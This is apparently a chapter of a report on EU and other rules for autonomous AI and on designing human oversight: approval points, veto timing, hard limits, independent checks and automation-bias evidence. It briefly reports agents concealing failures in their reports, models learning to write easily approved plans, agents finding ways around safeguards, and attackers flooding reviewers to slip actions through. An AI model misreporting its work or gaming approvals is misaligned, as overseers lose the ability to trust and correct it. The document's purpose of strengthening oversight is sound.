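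A system's technology also determines who may assess it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, introduced codes for the outside bodies that check high-risk systems. A body applies for the technologies it is competent to assess, such as rule-based systems, machine learning on images, systems that learn from their environment, or generative AI. Agentic AI shares a code with other emerging technologies, and there is no code for a level of autonomy.

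None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| In an Annex III area, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component or regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.) The exemption is simple to apply to a fixed model, but when a model keeps learning, somebody has to decide when the accumulated changes amount to a significant design change, and the exemption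 includes no test for that.

### Self-evolving behaviour in the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Launer and Karrasch note that it has no transition period, so it will cover every machine that a manufacturer places on the market from that day.

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, third-party assessment is compulsory for the six categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the sixth is machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers of these products must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For machines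 in Part B, manufacturers can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply official standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission.

The level of automation does not affect this, which makes sense for safety functions because an emergency stop that waited for approval would be of little use.

Now suppose a manufacturer sells a grinding machine with a built-in monitor that stops the wheel when its vibrations suggest a crack. The monitor could work in three ways:

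1. It stops the wheel whenever vibration passes a fixed limit. The rule doesn't cover this.
2. It uses a model that keeps learning in the customer's factory. The rule covers this.
3. It uses a model that the manufacturer trained on thousands of wheels and froze before sale. Experts disagree about this one.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, estimates that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters, and argues that the rule covers them. In its view, their behaviour evolved during training, and the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from machine learning itself, whether or not the learning continues. Launer and Karrasch, who advise machine manufacturers at the law firm Osborne Clarke, argue that the rule doesn't cover a system that has finished training and no longer develops. Each reading suits its proponents' business, since Intertek sells assessments and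 the law firm's clients would have to pay for them.

The wording favours the narrow reading. The text already mentions machine learning, so "self-evolving" would add almost nothing if every learned model counted. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable hazards from self-evolving behaviour during a machine's life, which fits a model that changes after sale better than one that doesn't.

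The recital that explains the rule is less decisive. Gorenflos López quotes it as exempting software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The fixed vibration limit meets both conditions. The frozen model can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its responses in the ordinary sense, so it may meet only the first. Gorenflos López sees many gradations between the two extremes.

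The rule's purpose gives the broad reading some support. KAN's *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warned that designers of neural networks often can't explain a system's behaviour even afterwards. This makes it hard to assess the risk of relying on a neural network to protect people from moving parts. Freezing the model doesn't make it easier to explain, but it does ensure that the customer gets the version the manufacturer tested, which removes one of the main reasons for treating learned systems differently. The narrow reading seems better, but the case for it isn't strong enough for a manufacturer to risk a product on it.

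Official guidance has been slow to arrive. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the Commission's guide to the regulation, recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*. The group had to start from a proposal by the subgroup's leader. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters by 11 November, on subjects such as vibration and seat belts, but the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI don't discuss self-evolving behaviour.

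Four industry associations had complained that the meaning was unclear and asked that the AI provisions not apply until at least 24 months after the guidance. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay, arguing that it would create more uncertainty and more unsafe machines. The associations dropped the request in March 2026 without giving a reason.

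A manufacturer that can't wait could treat the frozen monitor as covered. This would be less of a burden than it might seem, because *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limits the compulsory assessment to the embedded system. The notified body would examine the monitor and leave the rest of the grinding machine to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer skips an assessment that turns out to be compulsory, it might have to take the machine off the market.

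Other parts of the regulation do take account of autonomy. One requirement covers control systems that have self-evolving behaviour or logic and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Launer and Karrasch explain that these systems must not act outside their defined range of movement or shift the limits of a safety function, and must record data on safety-related decisions. The learning monitor may get better at recognising cracks, but it must not raise a safety limit the manufacturer has set.

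Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, must have a permanent supervisory function, for example by remote control, and their safety functions must work without the operator. These requirements depend only on the machine's autonomy, so they also apply to a forklift that follows only written rules.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main rules

A machine with a high-risk AI system would originally have had to meet both the AI Act and machinery law in full. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A. For products covered by Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product's own law has to supply the requirements. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

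Article 14 will therefore not apply directly to a high-risk system in a machine. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect:

- the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy
- quality management by the provider
- the keeping of automatic logs
- monitoring after sale
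- the reporting of serious incidents.

These additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that the change brings no immediate new obligations for all machinery. The Machinery Regulation's existing requirements still apply from January 2027.

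The dispute over frozen models also affects which safety components are high-risk, because a safety component is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment. If the narrow reading is right and the grinding machine belongs to none of the other listed categories, its frozen monitor isn't high-risk, and the Commission's additions won't apply to it.

The argument for the move is that two laws on the same component would overlap, and that machinery has its own hazards and methods. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

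That saving may be modest. Two months before the change became law, the European Commission said the AI Act's existing provisions offered a way to comply with both laws within a single framework and avoid duplication. Manufacturers could already combine the technical documentation, for example. The benefit also depends on the quality of the new requirements, which nobody can judge until the Commission writes them. EUROGIP sees the change as a reorganisation of duties rather than a removal, but adds that its effect depends on what the Commission adds.

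There may also be a gap in the rules for factories that use these machines. The Commission doesn't have to copy Article 26, which obliges deployers to assign trained people to oversight, and the Machinery Regulation is mainly addressed to manufacturers. Employers still have duties under workplace safety law, but these don't deal specifically with overseeing AI. A manufacturer could supply a machine with a good stop button and clear displays to a factory that gives nobody time to monitor it.

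### Aviation, automated decisions and medical devices

Aviation has been in Section B from the start. The July changes widen the range of aviation rules in which the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account. EASA has published its own guidance on machine learning, which does use levels. In its 2024 concept paper, AI at level 1 assists a person, and AI at level 2 works with a person in a team. At level 3 the system decides and acts by itself, and people can override it at level 3A but not at 3B. The paper gives detailed objectives only for levels 1 and 2.

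The objectives that a developer must meet depend on both the level and the criticality of the function. A program that suggests a fuel-saving cruising altitude and one that suggests where to land after an engine failure may have the same level, because both only advise the pilot. But an error in the second could be catastrophic, so it needs stronger evidence that its model works. The reasoning behind the cost formula is similar. EASA limits its guidance to models that learn before deployment, so a model that kept learning in flight would fall outside it.

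Article 22 of the GDPR is much closer to a pure autonomy rule, because it makes no distinction between a written formula and a neural network. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

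Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22, as the Court of Justice showed in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no effective remedy, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

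On the OECD's scale, SCHUFA's system offers only human support. The court looked instead at how much the recommendation determined the outcome, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. An assessor should therefore check how often people depart from a system's recommendations, as well as who makes the final decision. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so it is worth checking the current text.)

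The FDA's *predetermined change control plans* deal with technology rather than autonomy. A manufacturer normally needs new approval for a significant change to a medical device, which would slow frequent retraining. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI in December 2024.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs, and it wants to retrain the model twice a year. Its plan would describe the planned changes, their benefits and risks, and how the company will collect data, retrain the model and test each version. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. If the company later wants the software to detect nail infections too, it will need a separate review because the plan doesn't cover that change.

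Whether a doctor confirms each result affects the device's overall risk, but not whether the company may have a plan for future changes. The AI Act also allows for planned changes to a learning system. If the provider specified them at the first assessment, they don't count as a substantial modification and don't trigger a new assessment. Both approaches work only for changes the company can describe beforehand, so they suit scheduled retraining better than a model that changes with whatever data it receives.

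### Liability and the level of autonomy

So far the rules concern what a company must do before something goes wrong. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, published in 2025 by the think tank interface, proposes that liability for harm should shift from an agent's user to its developer as the agent becomes more autonomous. The proposal draws on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the company behind it is responsible for the way the car drives, and the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for it. That person must still take over when the car signals, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

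Making the developer pay when a user receives only the finished result is appealing because that user usually can't prevent a bad step, while the developer can improve the model. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one before it happens.

A rule that simply shifts liability from the user to the developer as autonomy increases is harder to apply to software agents than to cars, because users can often change the level of autonomy themselves. If someone turns off every permission prompt in a coding agent, perhaps against the developer's advice, the rule would move liability to the developer because of the user's choice. Conversely, a developer could keep liability with the user by adding an approval button to every step, knowing that nobody will read what they approve. A court could address this as the Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case, by looking at how much the person actually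 decided.

The level also doesn't show who shaped the model's behavior. If a customer has retrained an agent, the original developer may have had no way to prevent its mistakes, however autonomous the agent was.

European law already makes developers liable for some harm at every level of autonomy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As Launer and Karrasch explain, it treats software and AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable for defects even when they are not at fault. Courts consider a product's ability to keep learning, among other factors, when deciding whether it was defective. The directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury and damage to private property, but not for purely financial losses. If the online shop's refund agent sends a €50,000 voucher to the wrong people, who pays will depend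 mostly on the shop's contract with its supplier.

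## Setting the oversight for each level

Someone still has to decide who oversees the system, what they see and how they can intervene. Article 14 of the AI Act lists the powers an overseer must have, but a recruiter could have all those powers and no time to use them.

In a framework published in March 2026, Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which someone monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then watches the effect. Monitoring works only if the right signs reach the overseer in time and the overseer notices and correctly interprets them. To intervene effectively, the overseer needs the permission, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would still help. An assessor can therefore ask what information, time, skill and authority each overseer has.

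The framework adds a compliance layer to real-time and systemic oversight. People in this layer check whether the organisation is meeting its legal and contractual duties, and they can order changes. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting the oversight arrangements, which they filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. The exercise didn't measure whether oversight planned this way prevents more harm.

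### Human support: keeping the person able to disagree

The hiring case is an example of human support. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, one model transcribes them, and another scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. A hiring manager then decides whom to invite. Poor audio is known to make the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

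To disagree with a score, the manager needs to see more than the number. In the example, a tool warns the manager about poor audio and transcription errors. The manager also needs the skill to judge applicants without the score and the authority to ignore it. The manager is most likely to lack time, because they answer to a group leader for getting the job done quickly. Gaube and colleagues note that errors may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time for each. One technical safeguard would be to withhold the score when the transcript is unreliable, so that the manager has to watch the video.

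This level usually fails because people get used to agreeing. Someone who sees a score of 35 before watching the video will tend to look for reasons the applicant is weak. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests having people record their own view before they see the recommendation, or letting them choose whether and when to see it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a statistical reason for this. A reviewer who reads the machine's recommendation first no longer makes errors independently of the machine, so the review catches fewer errors than its record on cases reviewed without a recommendation would suggest.

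Recording a view first takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. An employer could limit this step to a random sample of applicants and those near the cut-off. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, since a manager who hasn't judged an applicant unaided for two years may no longer be able to.

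Some faults, such as lower scores for applicants with accents, need systemic oversight. In the example, a technician compares groups of applicants over time and can stop the scoring model.

If the scoring model keeps learning from the manager's invitations, and the manager mostly follows the scores, the model is partly learning from its own scores. The views the manager recorded before seeing the scores are then better evidence of the model's accuracy than the invitations are. An open-ended assistant, which might give any reason for rejecting someone, should have to cite the part of the interview that supports each reason. If a rejection would be hard to undo, a second person who hasn't seen the score can review the case before anyone sends the letter.

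### In the loop: choosing what needs approval

An owner can approve every action of an agent that takes three a day, but when an agent takes 300 actions on one task, approving each one becomes impossible, or at least meaningless. People then have to limit their approvals to certain points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the actions are.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It presents a thought experiment about two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions to refer to a person. One refers five actions, and the person reads each carefully. The other refers hundreds, nearly all harmless, and by the three-hundredth the person is clicking "approve" out of habit. A malicious action late in the queue gets through, so the guard that refers more actions gives the worse result. Reviewers do miss errors in practice, and an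 attacker could exploit this by flooding a reviewer with requests.

Singapore's government advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and for anything outside limits the user has set. For the letting agency's repair agent, that might mean requiring approval for bookings of £100 or more, a new contractor's first job, and any message telling a tenant that a repair can wait. The agent can move a visit from Tuesday to Wednesday without approval.

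*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: approval before an action, review of the result before the agent commits it or continues, and a halt when the agent meets a risk signal such as low confidence. The third lets most actions proceed without interruption, but it depends on the system detecting its own difficulties. Safin and Balta therefore distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a given step, from an escalation, which the agent starts when it judges that it shouldn't continue. An agent that is confidently wrong won't escalate, so an irreversible action should have a checkpoint.

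The approver also needs to see what they are approving. The letting agency's manager learns almost nothing from "Approve this booking?" A better request would give the contractor, address, time and price, the tenant's original message, the deadline for free cancellation, and perhaps a cheaper alternative. The original message matters because an agent's account can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and other work in which agents' reports concealed failures.

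According to *Agent-Native Applications*, the software should hold the action during the pause, show the reviewer the context, record the decision and then continue accordingly. The booking software should enforce this itself by refusing any job of £100 or more that lacks a recorded approval for that contractor and price. If the agent later changes the price, it has to ask again. If nobody answers, it books nothing. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a weaker control because the model may not follow it.

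Oversight usually fails through rubber-stamping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the wider problem *oversight saturation*, in which agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can handle. Rubber-stamping can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through, and until then the approval records look fine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking questions when the stakes rise. They warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people can adapt to it. For example, a manager who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the review window open without reading it.

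Reducing the number of requests treats the cause. Software can check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a contractor is insured, and the manager can review related actions as one batch. It also helps if the approver has nothing to gain from saying yes, as a manager with a bonus for fast repairs would.

Continued learning complicates oversight. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve plans that read smoothly, the developer treats those approvals as signs of success, and the model learns to write plans that are easy to approve. This can happen without anyone intending it. An organisation can reduce the risk by training only on approvals that someone has checked against the actual result.

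When an agent has open-ended tools, a list of actions that need approval will always be incomplete. It's safer to list the actions that may go ahead without approval and send everything else to the approver. When an action can't be undone, the agent can prepare a draft for the approver to commit, and a second person can approve the most serious cases.

### On the loop: whether a veto can arrive in time

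A veto works only if the person can notice, understand and stop an action before it does harm. The assessor has already measured how long a person needs to do this and how long the action takes to do harm, but only for a single action, and a busy supervisor may have several actions waiting.

Suppose the repair agent books small repairs and notifies the manager, who can cancel free of charge for 30 minutes. After that, the plumber sets off and the agency owes a call-out fee. The figures are invented:

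- The manager takes 12 minutes to notice the first alert.
- Understanding a booking takes 3 minutes.
- Cancelling it, or marking it as checked, takes 1 minute.

That makes 16 minutes, so a single booking leaves 14 minutes to spare. But in a cold snap, the agent makes a booking every 3 minutes and the manager needs 4 minutes to check each one. The manager falls another minute behind with every booking and finishes checking the *n*th one 15 + *n* minutes after its notice. The fifteenth check finishes exactly on the deadline, the sixteenth is a minute late, and each check after that is another minute late. The agency therefore loses its veto from the sixteenth booking, made 45 minutes into the rush, even though the manager is working without a break.

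Extending the cancellation period to an hour would only postpone the problem to the forty-sixth booking. Limiting the agent to twelve bookings an hour would solve it, because the manager would then have five minutes for each. The agency could also bring in a second person, as air traffic control does. Gaube and colleagues describe supervisors who monitor the traffic in each controller's sector and can split a sector that has too much.

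The assessor should use times from a bad day, since an average hides delays such as an afternoon when the manager is in a meeting. Timing should also start when the mistake is made. If the first sign of a mistake is a tenant complaining that an electrician has come to fix a leak, the harm has already happened, and a faster response from the manager wouldn't prevent it.

A person with a veto needs alerts that show which action will take effect first and how much time is left. They also need to know what normal work looks like and have the authority to stop one action without stopping them all. The software can delay each action, cap the number waiting, and hold all of them when nobody is on duty. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise actively on sensitive sites such as email.

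Even when there is enough time, attention fades during long quiet periods. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. They recommend breaks, shifts, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. Planting known errors in the agent's output can show whether the person is still paying attention.

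They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and its overseer has to follow the plan while the agent carries it out. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out some adaptation, and part of their evidence is users' own reports.

If a system on this level keeps learning, it must not treat silence as agreement, because the manager who cancelled nothing after the sixteenth booking hadn't approved anything. The manager's idea of normal behaviour also goes out of date as the model changes, so each update should come with a notice and a period of closer monitoring. People take longer to understand open-ended actions, which uses up the time for a veto, so unfamiliar ones should wait for approval. If an action becomes irreversible as soon as it happens,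 the system has to give notice beforehand and wait long enough for the slowest likely response.

### Out of the loop: limits beforehand, review afterwards

Automated insulin delivery still leaves people with a lot to do, even though most adjustments happen without anyone looking. A sensor measures glucose, and a pump adjusts the background supply of insulin, often while the user is asleep. A clinician chooses the treatment settings beforehand and reviews the records, every three months in the example by Gaube and colleagues. Alarms can wake the user, who may then override the pump.

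In between, technical safeguards have to do what a supervisor would have done. *Hard limits*, such as a maximum dose, restrict what the system can do regardless of what its model calculates. They should be in a part of the system that the model can't change. For the online shop's refund agent, the payment service could refuse any refund that is above a set amount or would push the day's total over a limit.

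An *independent check* tests the result using separate evidence. If someone sleeps on a glucose sensor, the pressure can make it read too low. A second program that uses the same sensor would get the same low reading as the pump and miss the error, but a fingertip blood test would show it.

Checks on language models can share errors in less obvious ways. Ghanem adapts a formula from research on software reliability. If *b* is the chance that a model makes an error on a given case, and *t* is the chance that the check misses it, the share of cases in which an error gets past both is

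average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose the repair agent handles 9,000 ordinary messages and 1,000 in slang. It ranks 1% of the ordinary ones wrongly and 11% of the slang ones. A second model misses 10% of errors in ordinary messages and 60% in slang. Averaged over all messages, the agent's error rate is 2% and the second model's miss rate is 15%. If the two were independent, 30 errors would get through, but 75 actually do, 66 of them in slang. Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual number to the expected one, here 2.5, the *coincident-failure ratio*, and suggests estimating it with test cases whose errors are known.

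Buying the second model from another company may not help much, because companies train their models on overlapping data. A different kind of method is more likely to fail on different cases. For example, a plain rule that sends every message containing "gas" or "alarm" to the emergency line would catch some errors that both models miss, but it would miss a message like "funny smell by the boiler".

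*Logs* should record the inputs, actions and model version, and be stored where the agent can't edit them. *Rollback* has to restore the agency's bookings or the shop's accounts as well as the earlier model, because restoring the model alone doesn't recover refunds that have already been issued.

An *automatic stop* needs a safe state to stop in. Stopping the refund agent leaves customers waiting, which is usually harmless. A pump that stopped supplying insulin could endanger its user, so it has to return to a manual mode. Air traffic can't pause, and many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft. A stop can also be gradual. The shop could first slow its agent down, then block payments while it continues to answer questions, and then shut it off.

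Oversight at this level fails when nobody goes back to review the system. The logs go unread, or the limits stay the same after the business has doubled in size. The review needs a named person, a set date, and paid time. The reviewer should check a random sample of cases as well as those that triggered an alarm, and needs enough skill to recognise a slow trend and the authority to tighten the limits or withdraw the system.

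If a model keeps learning, that learning must not be able to change its limits or its stop mechanism. Each new version should pass a fixed set of tests before it replaces the old one, which should stay available. An agent with open-ended tools needs a restricted environment, such as a sandbox or accounts with few permissions. If an action can't be undone, taking people out of the loop is hard to justify unless waiting for a person would be worse, as with an emergency brake. Otherwise, the system can prepare the action and leave the last step to a person.

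The table puts the four plans side by side.

| | Human support | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's job | Decide, with or without the advice | Approve or refuse selected actions | Watch, and veto if necessary | Set limits beforehand, review afterwards |
| Information | The original case and the system's known weaknesses | The exact action, the evidence and how to undo it | Alerts in order of urgency, with the time left | Logs, random samples and trends |
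| Time | Enough to judge the case unaided | Few enough requests to read each one | Less than the time to harm, even when busy | Fixed hours for review |
| Skill and authority | Can do the task alone; may ignore the advice | Can judge the action; loses nothing by refusing | Knows normal behaviour; can stop one action or all | Can read trends; may change limits or withdraw the system |
| Technical safeguards | Warnings; advice hidden until the person records a view | Approval enforced outside the model; no answer means no action | Delays, a cap on volume, a pause when nobody is on duty | Hard limits, independent checks, logs, rollback, automatic stop |
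| Typical failure | Agreeing by habit | Rubber-stamping | A veto that comes late or not at all | Errors that build up unseen |
| If it keeps learning | Compare it with views recorded beforehand | Train only on audited approvals | Never count silence as agreement | Test each version and keep the old one |
| If it acts open-endedly | Ask for evidence for each reason | Approve everything not on a permitted list | Hold unfamiliar actions for approval | Restrict tools, accounts and surroundings |
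| If actions can't be undone | Get a second, unaided opinion | Use drafts, and a second approver for grave cases | Give notice before the action, with a delay | Leave the last step to a person, unless waiting is worse |

### The dispute over full autonomy

Some researchers think that no set of safeguards justifies the highest level of autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed research and products and considered how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to people rise as users give up control.

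Mitchell and colleagues start from the errors that language models already make. When an agent controls more steps, one error can lead to others before anyone sees it, and actions that are safe individually may combine into something harmful. At the highest level of their autonomy scale, an agent writes and runs new code. At the four lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could open security gaps that its developers never foresaw, or find a way around a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

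A false alarm from 1980 is a strong example of why a person should stand between a warning and a war. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident also shows the value of an independent check, because those people needed a second source to compare with the first.

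The scope of the argument depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Mitchell and colleagues define it as being able to write and execute code *beyond predefined constraints*. The formula machine writes no code, so their objection doesn't apply to it. A coding agent confined to a sandbox is harder to classify, because it works within constraints but Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) applies the term to AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Most systems that the OECD would put at its highest level are not fully autonomous in that sense.

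One reply is that an agent can act alone within a bounded task. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which advocates letting agents act for users across online platforms, responds to Mitchell and colleagues that its agents would work within a delegated scope, use authenticated credentials and owe duties to their users. It concedes that failures can still spread from one agent to another. Mitchell and colleagues don't object to constrained agents, so the disagreement is about whether the constraints will hold. A spending limit will probably hold if the bank enforces it, whatever code the agent writes, but it may not if it exists only in the agent's instructions.

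Others reply that some work is too fast, or there is too much of it, for people to supervise each action. Ghanem points to the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, where the rules banned human help. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted in software, and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code. The average cost per task was about $152. Requiring human approval for every step would have made the systems much slower for little gain, at least in a contest where a bad patch harmed nobody.

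Feng and colleagues add that human intervention can make a result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. They also think full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where actions can't affect the outside world, although they say its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

These replies don't show that an agent can safely do without people altogether. Ghanem would base the amount of autonomy allowed on an action's consequences, its reversibility, the time available, how well someone can verify the result, and whether an attacker might interfere. People would still decide what the system should do, answer for it, and be able to halt it as a last resort. This is close to the plan for a system with the human out of the loop.

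The case against full autonomy is strongest for an agent that has open-ended tools, access to live systems and nothing outside the model to limit it. Adding an approval button would be a weak remedy, given what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports about tired approvers, and restricting what the agent can access does more. The online shop can justify letting its agent pay €20 refunds all night, but it has no good reason to give the agent a login that works for any amount.

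## Testing whether the oversight works

Competent reviewers may catch few errors even when the oversight plan gives them the right information and powers. The cost estimates for the online shop's refund agent assume reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the refunds they check. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, caught only 44% of the errors the researchers had planted in its output. If the shop's reviewers did no better, reviewing every refund would let through about 11 errors a month instead of 6, and the total cost would be about €43,000 instead of €28,000. The approval records would look almost the same, with 9 refunds stopped out of 10,000 instead of 14.

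The shop can measure what share of errors its reviewers actually catch by introducing some on purpose. It can use research on why people miss errors to decide what to test.

### Lost practice, automation bias and fading attention

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes how operators lose practice when designers automate most of a job. The operators keep only the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, including the tiring one of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. They therefore need more training than before, even though a machine that rarely fails seems to call for less.

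There is some evidence from medicine that people lose skills this way. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. After the AI was introduced, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort by doctors might explain part of the fall.

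Automation bias can lead even people who have kept their skills to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow the system's advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to mental shortcuts and to a belief that the machine judges better than people do. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

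Automation bias varies between groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The experiment measured only how often people followed bad advice, not how often they would miss something the AI failed to mention. Gan and Gan note that experts are prone to automation bias too, and that training and instructions have not prevented it.

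Attention also fades when nearly every case is fine. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Frequent requests for approval make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners and found that how closely people watch an agent depends on trust, time and fatigue, as well as risk.

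### Evidence on taking over from a machine

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight. A person might take over when the system fails, catch its individual errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone.

The main evidence on people taking over from automation is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it automated the same function at a higher level, or if it also automated a later function, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1.

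With more automation, people and machine together performed better while the machine worked (0.51, from 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34, from nine). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder. The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments where automation extended from analysis to choosing the action (0.68 and −0.90), but few of these measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is uncertain. Most of the 18 experiments used students.

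*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. With more automation, they handled failures no worse and were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning advise caution in applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

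Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't properly test the effect. A valve in the plant would not close, but the software that guided the crews kept working, and good software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance. The experimenters measured awareness by asking which readings were important, but a crew in trouble needs to know what the readings are.

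These objections seem sound, although they come from the researchers whose theory was being criticised. They don't confirm the theory, which remains untested in experienced crews. An organisation that relies on people to take over should therefore switch the system off, under safe conditions, and see what its own staff can do.

### Evidence on people and AI working together

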